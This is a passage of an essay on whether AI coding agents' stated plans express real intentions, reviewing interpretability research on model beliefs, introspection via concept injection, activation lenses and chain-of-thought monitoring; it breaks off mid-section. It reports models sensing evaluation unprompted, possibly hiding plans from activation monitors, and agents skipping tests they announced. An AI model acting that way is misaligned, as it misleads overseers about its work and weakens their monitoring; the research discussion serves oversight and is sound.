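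The resemblance to human intention is weakest in commitment. A human intention is supposed to rule out the alternatives, but while the "rabbit" feature was active, so were features for "habit" and "grab it", and all of them influenced the line. Software then picks each word partly at random, so Claude might end the poem with "rabbit" seven times out of ten and with something else the other three times.

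Williams looked for commitment in the activations, but an agent might get some of its commitment from its own text. Once an agent has written "I will run the tests", it has picked one option. That sentence stays in its input, so it could commit the agent to that option and keep the agent committed. If so, the agent would sometimes form an intention by stating it, with no earlier commitment for the sentence to express. People also sometimes make up their minds by saying what they will do.

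### Testing whether models have beliefs

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applied an interpretationist test to belief. The study gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to decide whether to test patients for chronic kidney disease, judge from transcripts of the party game Werewolf whether a given player was the werewolf, and forecast the results of social science experiments. The most capable models were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the least capable included Google's small Gemma 3 4B.

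For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three of them asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For each yes-or-no decision, they used the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

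where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The formula means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For each decision, α and β determine how strong the belief has to be before "yes" becomes the likelier answer, and how sharply the model switches. The formula needs to be this simple, because a flexible enough one could fit any set of answers, however incoherent.

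After estimating α and β from one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* in new cases from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by how often they ranked cases in the right order, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

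The researchers also worded the same choice in three ways that should all lead to the same decision. They told a model to say yes if the probability was above one in three, told it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or told it that saying yes was a bet that would win two points if right and lose one if wrong. Weaker models often needed to be more confident to say yes when the choice was worded as a bet, but the strongest model showed little difference.

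This is strong evidence that we can usefully describe capable models as having beliefs, at least about one-off questions with two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models really believe anything, though an interpretationist would have little reason to deny it.

We learn less about intention from the study. The models had beliefs about patients, players and experiments, not about what they themselves would do. The researchers supplied the goals in the prompts, and no model had to stick to a decision. Two agents could both believe that the tests will probably pass when only one intends to run the tests. To study intention in the same way, researchers could try to infer a single commitment from an agent's stated plan, its preparations and the conflicting tasks it turns down, then check whether that commitment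 predicts what the agent does next. If strong cognitivism is true, they would also need to find that the agent believes it will act, which they could test by adapting Smolin and Wilder's method.

### When a model's statements conflict

The coding agent described earlier says it will run the tests, but tells a user who asks that the chance it will do so is one in five. It is hard to establish which of these statements the agent believes, for several reasons.

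Smolin and Wilder discuss a model that calls an event 60% likely but refuses a bet on it at two to one, even though the bet would gain it 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. Their results for weaker models suggest that the estimate and the decision may both depend on the same underlying belief, with the model demanding more confidence for a bet than the odds require. If so, the refusal doesn't show that the model disbelieves its own estimate. People who dislike risk also refuse such bets, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs.

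A model's beliefs can also change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. So an agent may have expected to run the tests when it stated its plan, then changed its mind while working out an answer to the user's question.

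If an evaluator asks both questions in one conversation, the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. The agent may then give a high probability only because it has already said that it will run the tests. Asking in separate conversations avoids this, but then the answers come from different runs, which may not share a belief. If the evaluator asks the agent which statement it really meant, the agent produces a third statement with the same problems.

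The best approach using outputs alone is to ask both questions many times in different words and see which answer better predicts the agent's other answers and choices. If neither answer is a better predictor, the agent may not have a settled belief about whether it will run the tests.

### The argument that models' outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that sentences need certain intentions behind them to mean anything, and that language models lack these intentions. If they are right, a coding agent's statement "I will run the tests" is neither true nor false, even if the agent skips them. This conflicts with the view that the conventions of English are enough to make the sentence true or false.

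Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone who hears her takes her to mean a baseball bat. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, so her intention must help determine what her word meant. They argue that this applies to all words, because sounds and marks have no meaning by themselves and speakers have to be following one set of conventions rather than another. The intentions can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

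Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), argue that a word's history can largely determine what it refers to. Adapting an old example, they imagine someone who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she refers to Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him and what she says is false. Language models also learned their words from people who used them meaningfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker has to intend to use a name as others do. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require such an intention, but only a very slight one, and leave open whether language models can have it.

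Grindrod (2024) argues that we should judge models' outputs by theories of how words in a public language get their meaning, rather than theories of how thoughts get theirs. This seems sensible for deciding whether a stated plan can be true, since even a sentence on a fortune cookie slip can be true.

The second premise, that models lack even implicit intentions, is also open to doubt. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment, but that is true only of the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer of the network then updates the numbers using the surrounding words, so the model can represent the two uses differently. If one of these representations causes the model to write "bat", that looks a lot like the implicit intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe in Sita.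 They also object that software picks a model's words partly at random, which can produce inconsistent answers. But Smolin and Wilder left this randomness on, and the best models' answers still fitted together well.

An agent's stated plan can be false even if nothing settles exactly what its words mean. If an agent says it will run "the tests" before merging a change, that might mean every test in the project or only those for the file it changed. If it merges the change without running any tests, its statement is false on either interpretation.

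### Asserting and promising

Philosophers who think that language models can't assert or promise anything often argue that the models lack intentions. Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that speech acts require intentions about other minds, and that the models can't have these. The paper takes no position on whether language models have intentions in general.

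On a traditional analysis, people who assert that it is raining intend their hearers to believe it, and to do so partly because they recognise that intention. To have such an intention, a speaker needs a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain behaviour. Tiehen treats theory of mind as a theory about causes, such as how beliefs and desires together cause actions, and denies that language models can understand causes.

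That last step relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that no system can learn what causes what from correlations alone. Tiehen illustrates this with church records from Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month, probably because droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. Someone who knew only the correlation couldn't tell whether praying would bring rain.

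If Tiehen is right, a coding agent can't promise to run the tests. It might still intend to run them, since that intention is about tests, not about anyone's mind. The argument therefore leaves open whether a stated plan can sincerely express an intention. Tiehen also accepts that the argument may fail if speech acts only need to express the speaker's state of mind, not produce one in the hearer.

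One objection is that language models do well on theory of mind tests. In one study Tiehen cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about deeply nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another wants a third to believe, while human adults answered 82% correctly. Tiehen replies that models can do this by learning how words such as "believe" and "want" are used together, without understanding the states themselves.

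More recent evidence makes this reply less convincing. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) probed six models and found that they represented what the sender of a message was trying to achieve, even when the message didn't say so. The models didn't always act on this information, which is another reason to test dispositions separately from representations. Tiehen could say that these representations are still only statistical. But the text that models learn from includes explanations of causes and reports of experiments, not just correlations. A coding agent can also intervene for itself, which someone with only the church records couldn't do. For example, it can change one line, run the program again and see that the error has gone. I think the claim that models can't understand causes is the weakest part of Tiehen's argument.

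In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Williams and Bayne take a middle position on whether chatbots make assertions. According to the abstract on Iwan Williams's PhilPeople page, they find weighty considerations on both sides and, drawing on how assertion develops in children, propose a category of "proto-assertion" for chatbots. They reject the suggestions that chatbots assert only on someone else's behalf and that we are merely pretending when we treat them as asserting.

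We could extend this idea to promises. A small child may say "I'll tidy up", and mean it, before understanding that the words create an obligation. It would be reasonable to ask whether the child was sincere, but harsh to accuse the child of breaking a promise. If coding agents have intentions at all, it might likewise be reasonable to ask whether their stated plans are sincere without treating them as promises.

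### Starting from what chatbots do

Hattiangadi, Schoubye and Tiehen all argue from something that language models supposedly lack. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this a "game of lacks" and prefer to start from what they think we observe chatbots doing, such as understanding and answering a question about the capital of France. They argue that a system with abilities like these also has others. If it answers questions, it has beliefs, and if it makes suggestions, it has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

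They also identify two fallacies in sceptical arguments. The first is to conclude that because a language model predicts text, it does nothing else. This is much like the "redescription fallacy" that Millière and Buckner describe. A hundred-dollar bill consists of dyed fibres, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. The second is to treat poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts or plans. Likewise, a coding agent that sometimes forgets to run the tests may still have intended to run them.

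A sceptic will object to the starting point and say that ChatGPT only seems to understand the question. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say it understands mean this literally. They may be right about that, but people can speak literally and still be wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen note that we readily say a robotic arm "intends" to pick up a cup of water, so ordinary descriptions are not a demanding test. The direct argument is also stronger for belief than for commitment, because we can see immediately that ChatGPT has given the right answer about France, whereas one sentence about running tests doesn't show that an agent has settled on running them.

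### Whose intention it would be

Another objection is that a language model has no single set of goals to express. Depending on the prompt, the same model will play a careful engineer or a careless one, and the two will announce different plans. On this view, "I will run the tests" is what the character would say and doesn't express an intention of the model's own.

The comparison with acting is useful, but we normally think of actors as having intentions of their own, so the comparison can't show that no intentions are present. It also fails when the model has tools. An actor who plays a pickpocket gives the wallet back after the show, but if a coding agent plays a careless engineer and merges a change without testing it, the project now contains untested code. So if the character's "goals" control what the agent does, they matter to the user, whether or not they also belong to something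 behind the character.

The intention could belong to the model, the character or the running instance, which are also the candidates for being the speaker. The model can have general dispositions, such as a tendency to test changes before merging them, but nothing in its weights concerns this particular change. An intention to test *this* change is more plausibly a state of the instance, whose text includes the user's request and the agent's plan.

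Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that we need evidence about both the model and the particular instance. Evidence about a model's belief from one piece of reasoning usually helped predict its answers after a different piece of reasoning about the same case, but evidence from the same reasoning predicted them better. The same is probably true of intentions. An engineer who has watched the model test its last forty changes has some evidence of what it will do next time, but should give more weight to what the current instance has already said and done.

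The character a model is trained to play may explain why its instances behave alike. If developers have trained a model to write as a careful Assistant, many instances will state careful plans, and may carry them out for the same reason. But a language model can also represent the intentions of other people and characters, which helps it predict what they will say. Researchers who find a representation of an intention to run tests would have to check that it controls the agent's own actions, and isn't a representation of what the user or a fictional character intends.

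### When the question of sincerity arises

Before asking whether a particular stated plan is sincere, we need to establish that the speaker is capable of having and expressing intentions. This requires at least the following:

1. We can say which model, character or instance is the speaker, and the same one produces the actions that the plan is about.
2. The plan is definite enough for some conduct to count as carrying it out and some as failing to.
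3. The speaker can have states that concern its own future actions, as distinct from the state of the world or what somebody else will do.
4. Those states can direct its behaviour, so that it finds another way to do what it planned when the usual way is blocked.
5. The states can amount to commitments, which rule out conflicting options and last until there is a reason to reconsider. If cognitivism is true, they also have to include or come with a belief that the speaker will act.
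6. What the speaker says about its plans depends, at least sometimes, on these states.

Promises may require more, such as an understanding of other minds and the standing to take on an obligation. For current language models, commitment is the most doubtful requirement on the list. Experiments on introspection are needed to determine whether their statements depend on the right states.

If an agent fails to meet these conditions, we shouldn't call its plans honest or dishonest. We can still ask whether "I will run the tests" turned out to be true, how often the agent runs the tests after saying so, and whether writing the sentence made it more likely to run them. If a company shows customers the agent's plans as assurances while knowing that the agent often doesn't follow them, the company is misleading its customers, whatever the agent intends.

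## Checking a report of a plan against the system's internal states

Even if a coding agent has internal states that direct its behaviour, what it writes about its plans may be unrelated to those states, because it learned to write such sentences from human text. Researchers can investigate this more directly in a model than in a person, by altering the model's activations and seeing whether its reports change.

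### Four criteria for an introspective report

Suppose a user asks an agent about a word it has just written, and it answers, "I was planning to say that." *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria that such an answer must meet to count as introspective. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested the company's Claude models.

The first criterion is accuracy. The answer has to be true, so the model must really have been planning to say the word.

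The second is grounding, which means the plan has to cause the answer, so that if the model had been planning to say something else, it would have answered differently. A true answer can fail this test. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because its developers trained it to. A model that had learned always to say "I meant that" would usually be right too, but its answer wouldn't depend on what it had planned.

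The third criterion, internality, excludes answers that the model infers from its own earlier text. If the agent rereads its reply, sees that the word fits and concludes that it must have planned the word, it is making an inference that anyone with the transcript could make.

The fourth criterion is metacognitive representation. The model has to represent the fact that it had the plan, not just put the plan into words. Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The answer would be correct, although nothing in the model had registered the thought before the word appeared. Lindsey could test for this only indirectly, by asking questions that the model couldn't answer just by having a tendency to say a word,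 such as whether it noticed anything unexpected.

Strictly, these criteria apply to reports of intention, and "I will run the tests" may express an intention without reporting it. But grounding matters for both expressions and reports. If an agent would have written that sentence whatever it intended, the sentence is not evidence of its intention.

### A word the model disowns

One of Lindsey's experiments tests almost exactly the answer "I was planning to say that." It works as follows.

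1. The researcher shows the model a sentence and asks for the word that comes to mind.
2. Instead of letting the model answer, the researcher fills in a random word, such as "bread", as though the model had written it.
3. The researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Typically the model says, correctly, that it was an accident.
4. The researcher repeats the conversation, but this time adds a pattern that represents bread to the model's activations while it processes the original sentence, before the forced answer.
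5. The researcher asks the same question, and the model is now more likely to say that it meant the word.

Lindsey calls step 4 concept injection. To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words.

The model could recognise a forced word in step 3 in two ways. It could reread the text and work out what it would have said, or it could compare the word with its activations from just before the answer. The injection changes those activations but not the text, so if the model relied only on the text, it should still disown "bread".

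Lindsey ran the experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and forced words. As a control, injecting a concept unrelated to the forced word didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting the matching concept too late, during the question about whether the word was an accident. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it. Of the nine Claude models in the study, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drop in how often they disowned the word, and many of the others showed a smaller drop.

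When a model accepted the word, it invented a reason for having thought of it. In one case, the explanation for "bread" was so strained that the model then withdrew its claim. Lindsey didn't count such cases as disowning the word, so the results include some weak acceptances.

This is good evidence that some of the models' answers about what they meant to say are grounded and internal. But in the trials that show this, the answer is wrong, because the model had never chosen to say "bread". It is as if someone forged the entry "buy bread" in your diary, and you read it and told a friend that you had been planning to buy some. The experiment shows that models' answers sometimes depend on an internal record of this kind, and that someone with access to their activations can forge it.

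It is less clear that the record is of an intention. Lindsey suggests that the model may have a circuit that measures how likely a word was, given the model's earlier activations. Because the software picks the Assistant's words from the model's predictions, Lindsey calls these predictions the Assistant's "intentions". On this reading, "I meant to say bread" means "bread was a likely next word". Lindsey also suggests that noticing unlikely words would help the model resist users who write words as if the Assistant had said them, to get it to do things it would otherwise refuse.

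Ratoff, who thinks that intentions are predictions, might accept the label "intention". But on the planning theory, an intention has to rule out alternatives and lead the agent to look for ways to carry it out, and neither can happen in a one-word answer. An intention to run the tests before merging also has to last through dozens of commands, whereas the experiment concerns only what the model was about to say next.

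### Noticing an inserted concept

In a companion experiment, Lindsey told models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. An answer counted only if the model said it had detected something before it mentioned the concept, because a model that mentioned the concept first could have noticed the word in its own output. When Lindsey injected nothing, the publicly released models reported a thought in none of 100 trials.

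Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, so the patterns weren't simply making it agreeable. It still succeeded in 18% of trials when the prompt let it talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it wasn't claiming to detect a thought just so that it could mention the concept. But its success depended heavily on being told what to look for. When Lindsey only asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

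In one of the failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's wording but not its report about itself.

These figures make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose that half of 100 trials contain an injection, and that the model says "no" whenever it doesn't detect one. It will say "yes" 10 times, always correctly, and "no" 90 times, 40 of them wrongly. If agents detect their own plans about as well as this, an agent that denies having an undisclosed plan gives its user little reassurance. But the models Lindsey tested date from 2025 and earlier, and the two most capable did best, so newer models may do better.

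### Could an outsider have given the same report?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that strong introspection requires privileged access, meaning that a report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, define a strict version of privileged access, in which the model can access a fact because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output can't reliably infer that fact.

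Many stated plans would fail this test. If a user has told the agent to run the test suite before merging, anyone who reads the request can guess that the agent plans to do so. The agent's report of that plan may be correct, but the agent could have inferred it from the request as well.

Singh and colleagues found this problem in earlier research by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new ones. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could monitor its activations. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the numbers that the model assigns to each token before its layers process them, and these classifiers did as well or better. In another version of the task, the groups reflected whether the sentences described something unethical, which the model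 could judge from their meaning. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels to remove this clue, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the larger group.

Their second requirement, that the model represent something *about* its own states, resembles Lindsey's fourth criterion. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passes a threshold might be very reliable without representing its activations as altered.

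Lindsey's experiment with injected thoughts ensures privileged access, because the text never reveals the concept. But it has only normal and altered trials, so a model that detects only that something is odd will give the same answers as one that detects an injection. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic, while its activations were left alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two models whose activations anyone can study, reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original trials. But they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had been manipulated, and they couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection when offered both as answers. Outsiders can't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so we don't know whether those models would pass it.

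The objection has less force against the experiment with the disowned word. A general sense that something was odd would not explain why the model accepted "bread" when Lindsey had injected bread but not when the injected concept was unrelated. But a circuit that compares a word with an earlier prediction needn't represent that prediction as the model's own plan, so the second requirement remains unmet. This may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether to rely on the report, but it matters more if the question is whether the agent knows what it intends.

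If models could control their own activations, they might be able to hide a plan from researchers looking for it. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 had some control of this kind. While copying an unrelated sentence, it represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to. But that instruction named the concept, and Aoki and colleagues set a harder task. A model wrote the same sentence 50 times and after each attempt received a score computed from its activations. It was told to maximise the score but not what the score measured. Across four Llama and Qwen models, the effects were small and varied between models and datasets. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who hopes to check plans by reading activations, at least with models like these.

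### Reporting how a decision was made

An explanation of a plan often describes how the planner weighed the options. For example, an AI agent might say that it will skip the tests because it cares more about speed than safety. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could report such weightings correctly.

Researchers invented 100 decision makers, including Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each of them random weights between −100 and +100 for five features, such as ceiling height. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 examples of these characters' choices, without stating the weights. They calculated the weights each model was using from the choices it made after training. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature. The model couldn't work out the answer from common sense, because Macbeth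 was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and it couldn't see the choices it had made in other conversations.

The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in its actual weights. Without the training on choices, the same models scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports were better than guesses. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, which raised the correlations to about 0.75. This training also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers hadn't instilled.

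Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it that Macbeth likes low ceilings, and it could repeat that fact without monitoring its decisions. Its reports would be accurate but might not be based on the process that made the choices.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for that grounding inside the model. They repeated the training with Qwen3-32B, which learned to make the choices long before it could report on them. After 1,000 steps of training, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, even though nobody had trained it to report anything. Information about the preferences had also moved to earlier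 layers, where the parts of the network that put things into words may have been able to use it. In the smaller Qwen3-14B, restricting the training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports much more accurate.

The researchers then used the early and late versions of the larger model to make 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to making choices and to reporting on them. If the same components did both, that would suggest choices and reports had a common cause. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the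 model on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many components to recover the same share of their normal behaviour.

The scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method can't show whether a particular model is reporting accurately. A low score is especially hard to interpret, because a model might give correct reports through a mechanism unconnected to its choices. But the approach would suit stated plans well. If the components that lead a coding agent to write "I will run the tests" also help cause it to run them, the statement and the action probably have a common cause. Researchers could investigate this without first deciding which state, if any, is the intention.

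### Training models to report states that can be checked

Some facts about a model's internal states are easy to check. Many language models contain groups of small networks called experts, and at each layer a router chooses a few of them to process each token. Someone can ask a model which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" and compare its answer with the recorded ranking. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer such questions and named the ability after people's sense of where their limbs are.

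The models learned to report many of these facts, including which expert the router had chosen and how uncertain the model had been about the next token. They didn't learn to report how the router had divided its weight between the experts. Training changed the states the models were reporting, so Geiping had to take each correct answer from the model as it was at that moment. Otherwise the models would have learned to guess from the text. When two experts were so nearly tied that rounding differences decided between them, the models usually named one of the two but couldn't tell which one the router had picked.

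Geiping distinguishes this from introspection because the router's choice exists whether or not the model reports it, and an observer can look it up. No comparable record exists of an intention to run the tests. To train an agent to report its intentions in this way, researchers would first need to decide which activations count as an intention, and philosophers disagree about that.

Geiping's results give only slight support to the hope that practice on facts that can be checked would make models more honest or accurate about facts that can't. The trained models claimed to have human attributes less often and were slightly better at predicting how they would respond in hypothetical cases, but their honesty scores barely changed.

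### Finding the plan before the model acts on it

Researchers can look for a model's plan in its activations instead of asking the model about it. In an early success in 2025, Anthropic found that Claude's activations represented the word "rabbit" before it wrote a line ending with that word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers introduced a more general method, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is disposed to say at any point, even if it never says them.

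The lens measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the model's final layer, from which the model computes its next token. If *h*(ℓ, *t*) stands for the activations at layer ℓ while the model processes token *t*, the researchers calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for *t*′ at or after *t*.

Averaging over many positions in a thousand texts picks out a general disposition to say a word and removes effects that depend on one text. Multiplying a model's current activations by J(ℓ), then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every token in its vocabulary.

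For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night" and asked for a rhyme. At the start of the second line, before the model had written any of it, the lens showed "fight". The model then wrote, "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme had also changed, from "coming" to "morning". This is a small version of what Bratman expects of an intention, because the model chose earlier words to suit the ending.

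In another test, the model chose between A and B after learning how its last choice had turned out. The prompt included both strategies, repeating and switching, but before the model answered, the lens showed mainly words such as "repeat" after a good result and "switch" after a bad one. When the researchers swapped these representations, the model made the opposite choice. The lens had therefore shown a decision that affected what the model did.

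The study also suggests that what models report depends on a small part of what they represent, which may explain why reports only sometimes match internal states. The researchers divided the representation of a concept into the part that the lens picks up, which made up only 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport and name it, and swapped one of the two parts for the corresponding part of a different sport. The new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the small part, but in only 5% when they swapped the rest.

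Some of a model's behaviour doesn't depend on that part, so altering it can change what the model reports without changing what it does. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens's representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked about the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

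The same could happen with a coding agent. If training has made it routine for the agent to test code before merging it, the agent may do so without any plan that it could report. It may also sincerely report a plan, in the sense that the report matches one of its internal states, while another part of the network controls what it does. Researchers therefore need to show both that the report is grounded in an internal state and that the same state controls the action.

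The basic version of the lens only detects concepts that correspond to a single token, so it is better at finding "fight" than a plan such as "run the tests unless the server is down". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards some of the noisiest data and finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

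### Translating activations into text

A list of words may show that an agent has "tests" and "skip" in mind without showing how they are connected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that describes activations in ordinary language. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns activations into text, and the second estimates the original activations from that text alone. Both are trained to make the estimate accurate, so the text has to preserve information about the activations.

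During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, which was sensible because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The second copy might reconstruct the activations well from a description that would mislead a person. For instance, "the agent plans to skip the tests" and "the agent is considering whether to skip the tests" might be equally useful for reconstruction, but the difference matters to anyone judging what the agent intends.

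In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey says that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor models by inspecting their activations. For now, a translation of an agent's activations that contradicts its stated plan is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the agent was insincere.

### Chains of thought as reports

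The easiest place to look for an agent's plan is its chain of thought. People often read this text as a report of what is happening inside the model, but it can also be part of the process that leads to the decision, and these two roles have to be tested differently.

Sometimes a model has reached its answer before it writes any reasoning. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and used the Jacobian lens to follow the calculation. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the lens's list in successively later layers, before the model wrote anything. If the model had then explained the calculation in those three steps, its explanation would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have needed to write the explanation to find the answer. When a calculation is too long for a single pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the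 answer depends on the text.

Text that a model has to write to reach its decision is usually better evidence than text that only explains the decision, because the model can't leave out a step it needs. Researchers can test which kind a text is by changing it and letting the model continue. Suppose a coding agent writes, "This change affects payments, so I will run the tests first." An evaluator could replace "payments" with "a comment in the documentation" and see whether the agent still runs the tests. If it doesn't, the sentence influenced its decision. If it does, the stated reason may have been an afterthought, although the agent might also have looked at the code again and noticed that it affects payments.

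Even text that the decision depends on can omit something important. The agent might need its notes on the payments code to choose the right tests, but run them only because it suspects that someone is evaluating it. To measure how often this happens, researchers can add a possible influence to the prompt, such as a remark that the manager hates delays. They then take the cases in which the remark changes the decision and calculate how often the chain of thought doesn't mention it. This omission rate may be quite different for another kind of influence, especially one that training has discouraged the model from mentioning.

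Writing out its reasoning may also help a model report on itself. When Atkinson and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason before describing its preferences, its reports stayed fairly accurate even during the period of training when its reports without reasoning were poor. They tested this in the training of only one model, and the result doesn't show how the reasoning helped. The model may have imagined some choices and inferred its preferences from them. Such reports would be useful to a user, but they wouldn't meet Lindsey's criterion of internality, because the model would be drawing conclusions from its own text.

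Chains of thought are becoming less informative as models improve. Lindsey's December update reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model can do more of its thinking in a single pass, so it has to write out fewer of its decisions. A coding agent that once had to write "the tests are slow, so I'll skip them" may now be able to decide this without writing it down.

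## Checking a stated plan against what the system does

An evaluator who can't inspect a model's activations can still compare what an agent said it would do with what it then did. The evaluator should save the plan before the agent acts, because a model asked about it afterwards may invent an account that fits whatever happened, as Claude did when it explained why it had thought of the word "bread". The evaluator should also decide in advance what would count as carrying out the plan, because someone who decides after reading the log can make almost any run look like a success. If a coding agent says "I will run the tests before I merge the change", the evaluator should specify which tests it has to run and whether it has to wait for the results.

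It also helps to know how often the agent runs tests when nobody has mentioned them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which agents tried to repair faults in real software. In most runs, the researchers gave the agent a plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, then test the change. Without the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still did most of these steps, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly found the code and changed it without testing. So announcing a test and then running it would be better evidence of a connection between plan and action in DeepSeek-V3 than in GPT-5 mini, which may only be following a habit.

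### Do agents keep to the plans they write?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studies plans that models write for themselves. The researchers tested Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B on household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified). The model first chose a kind of plan, such as a fixed list of steps or a goal broken into subgoals, and wrote it out. The researchers then gave the plan to an agent running on the same model, which chose one action at a time and was free to depart from the plan.

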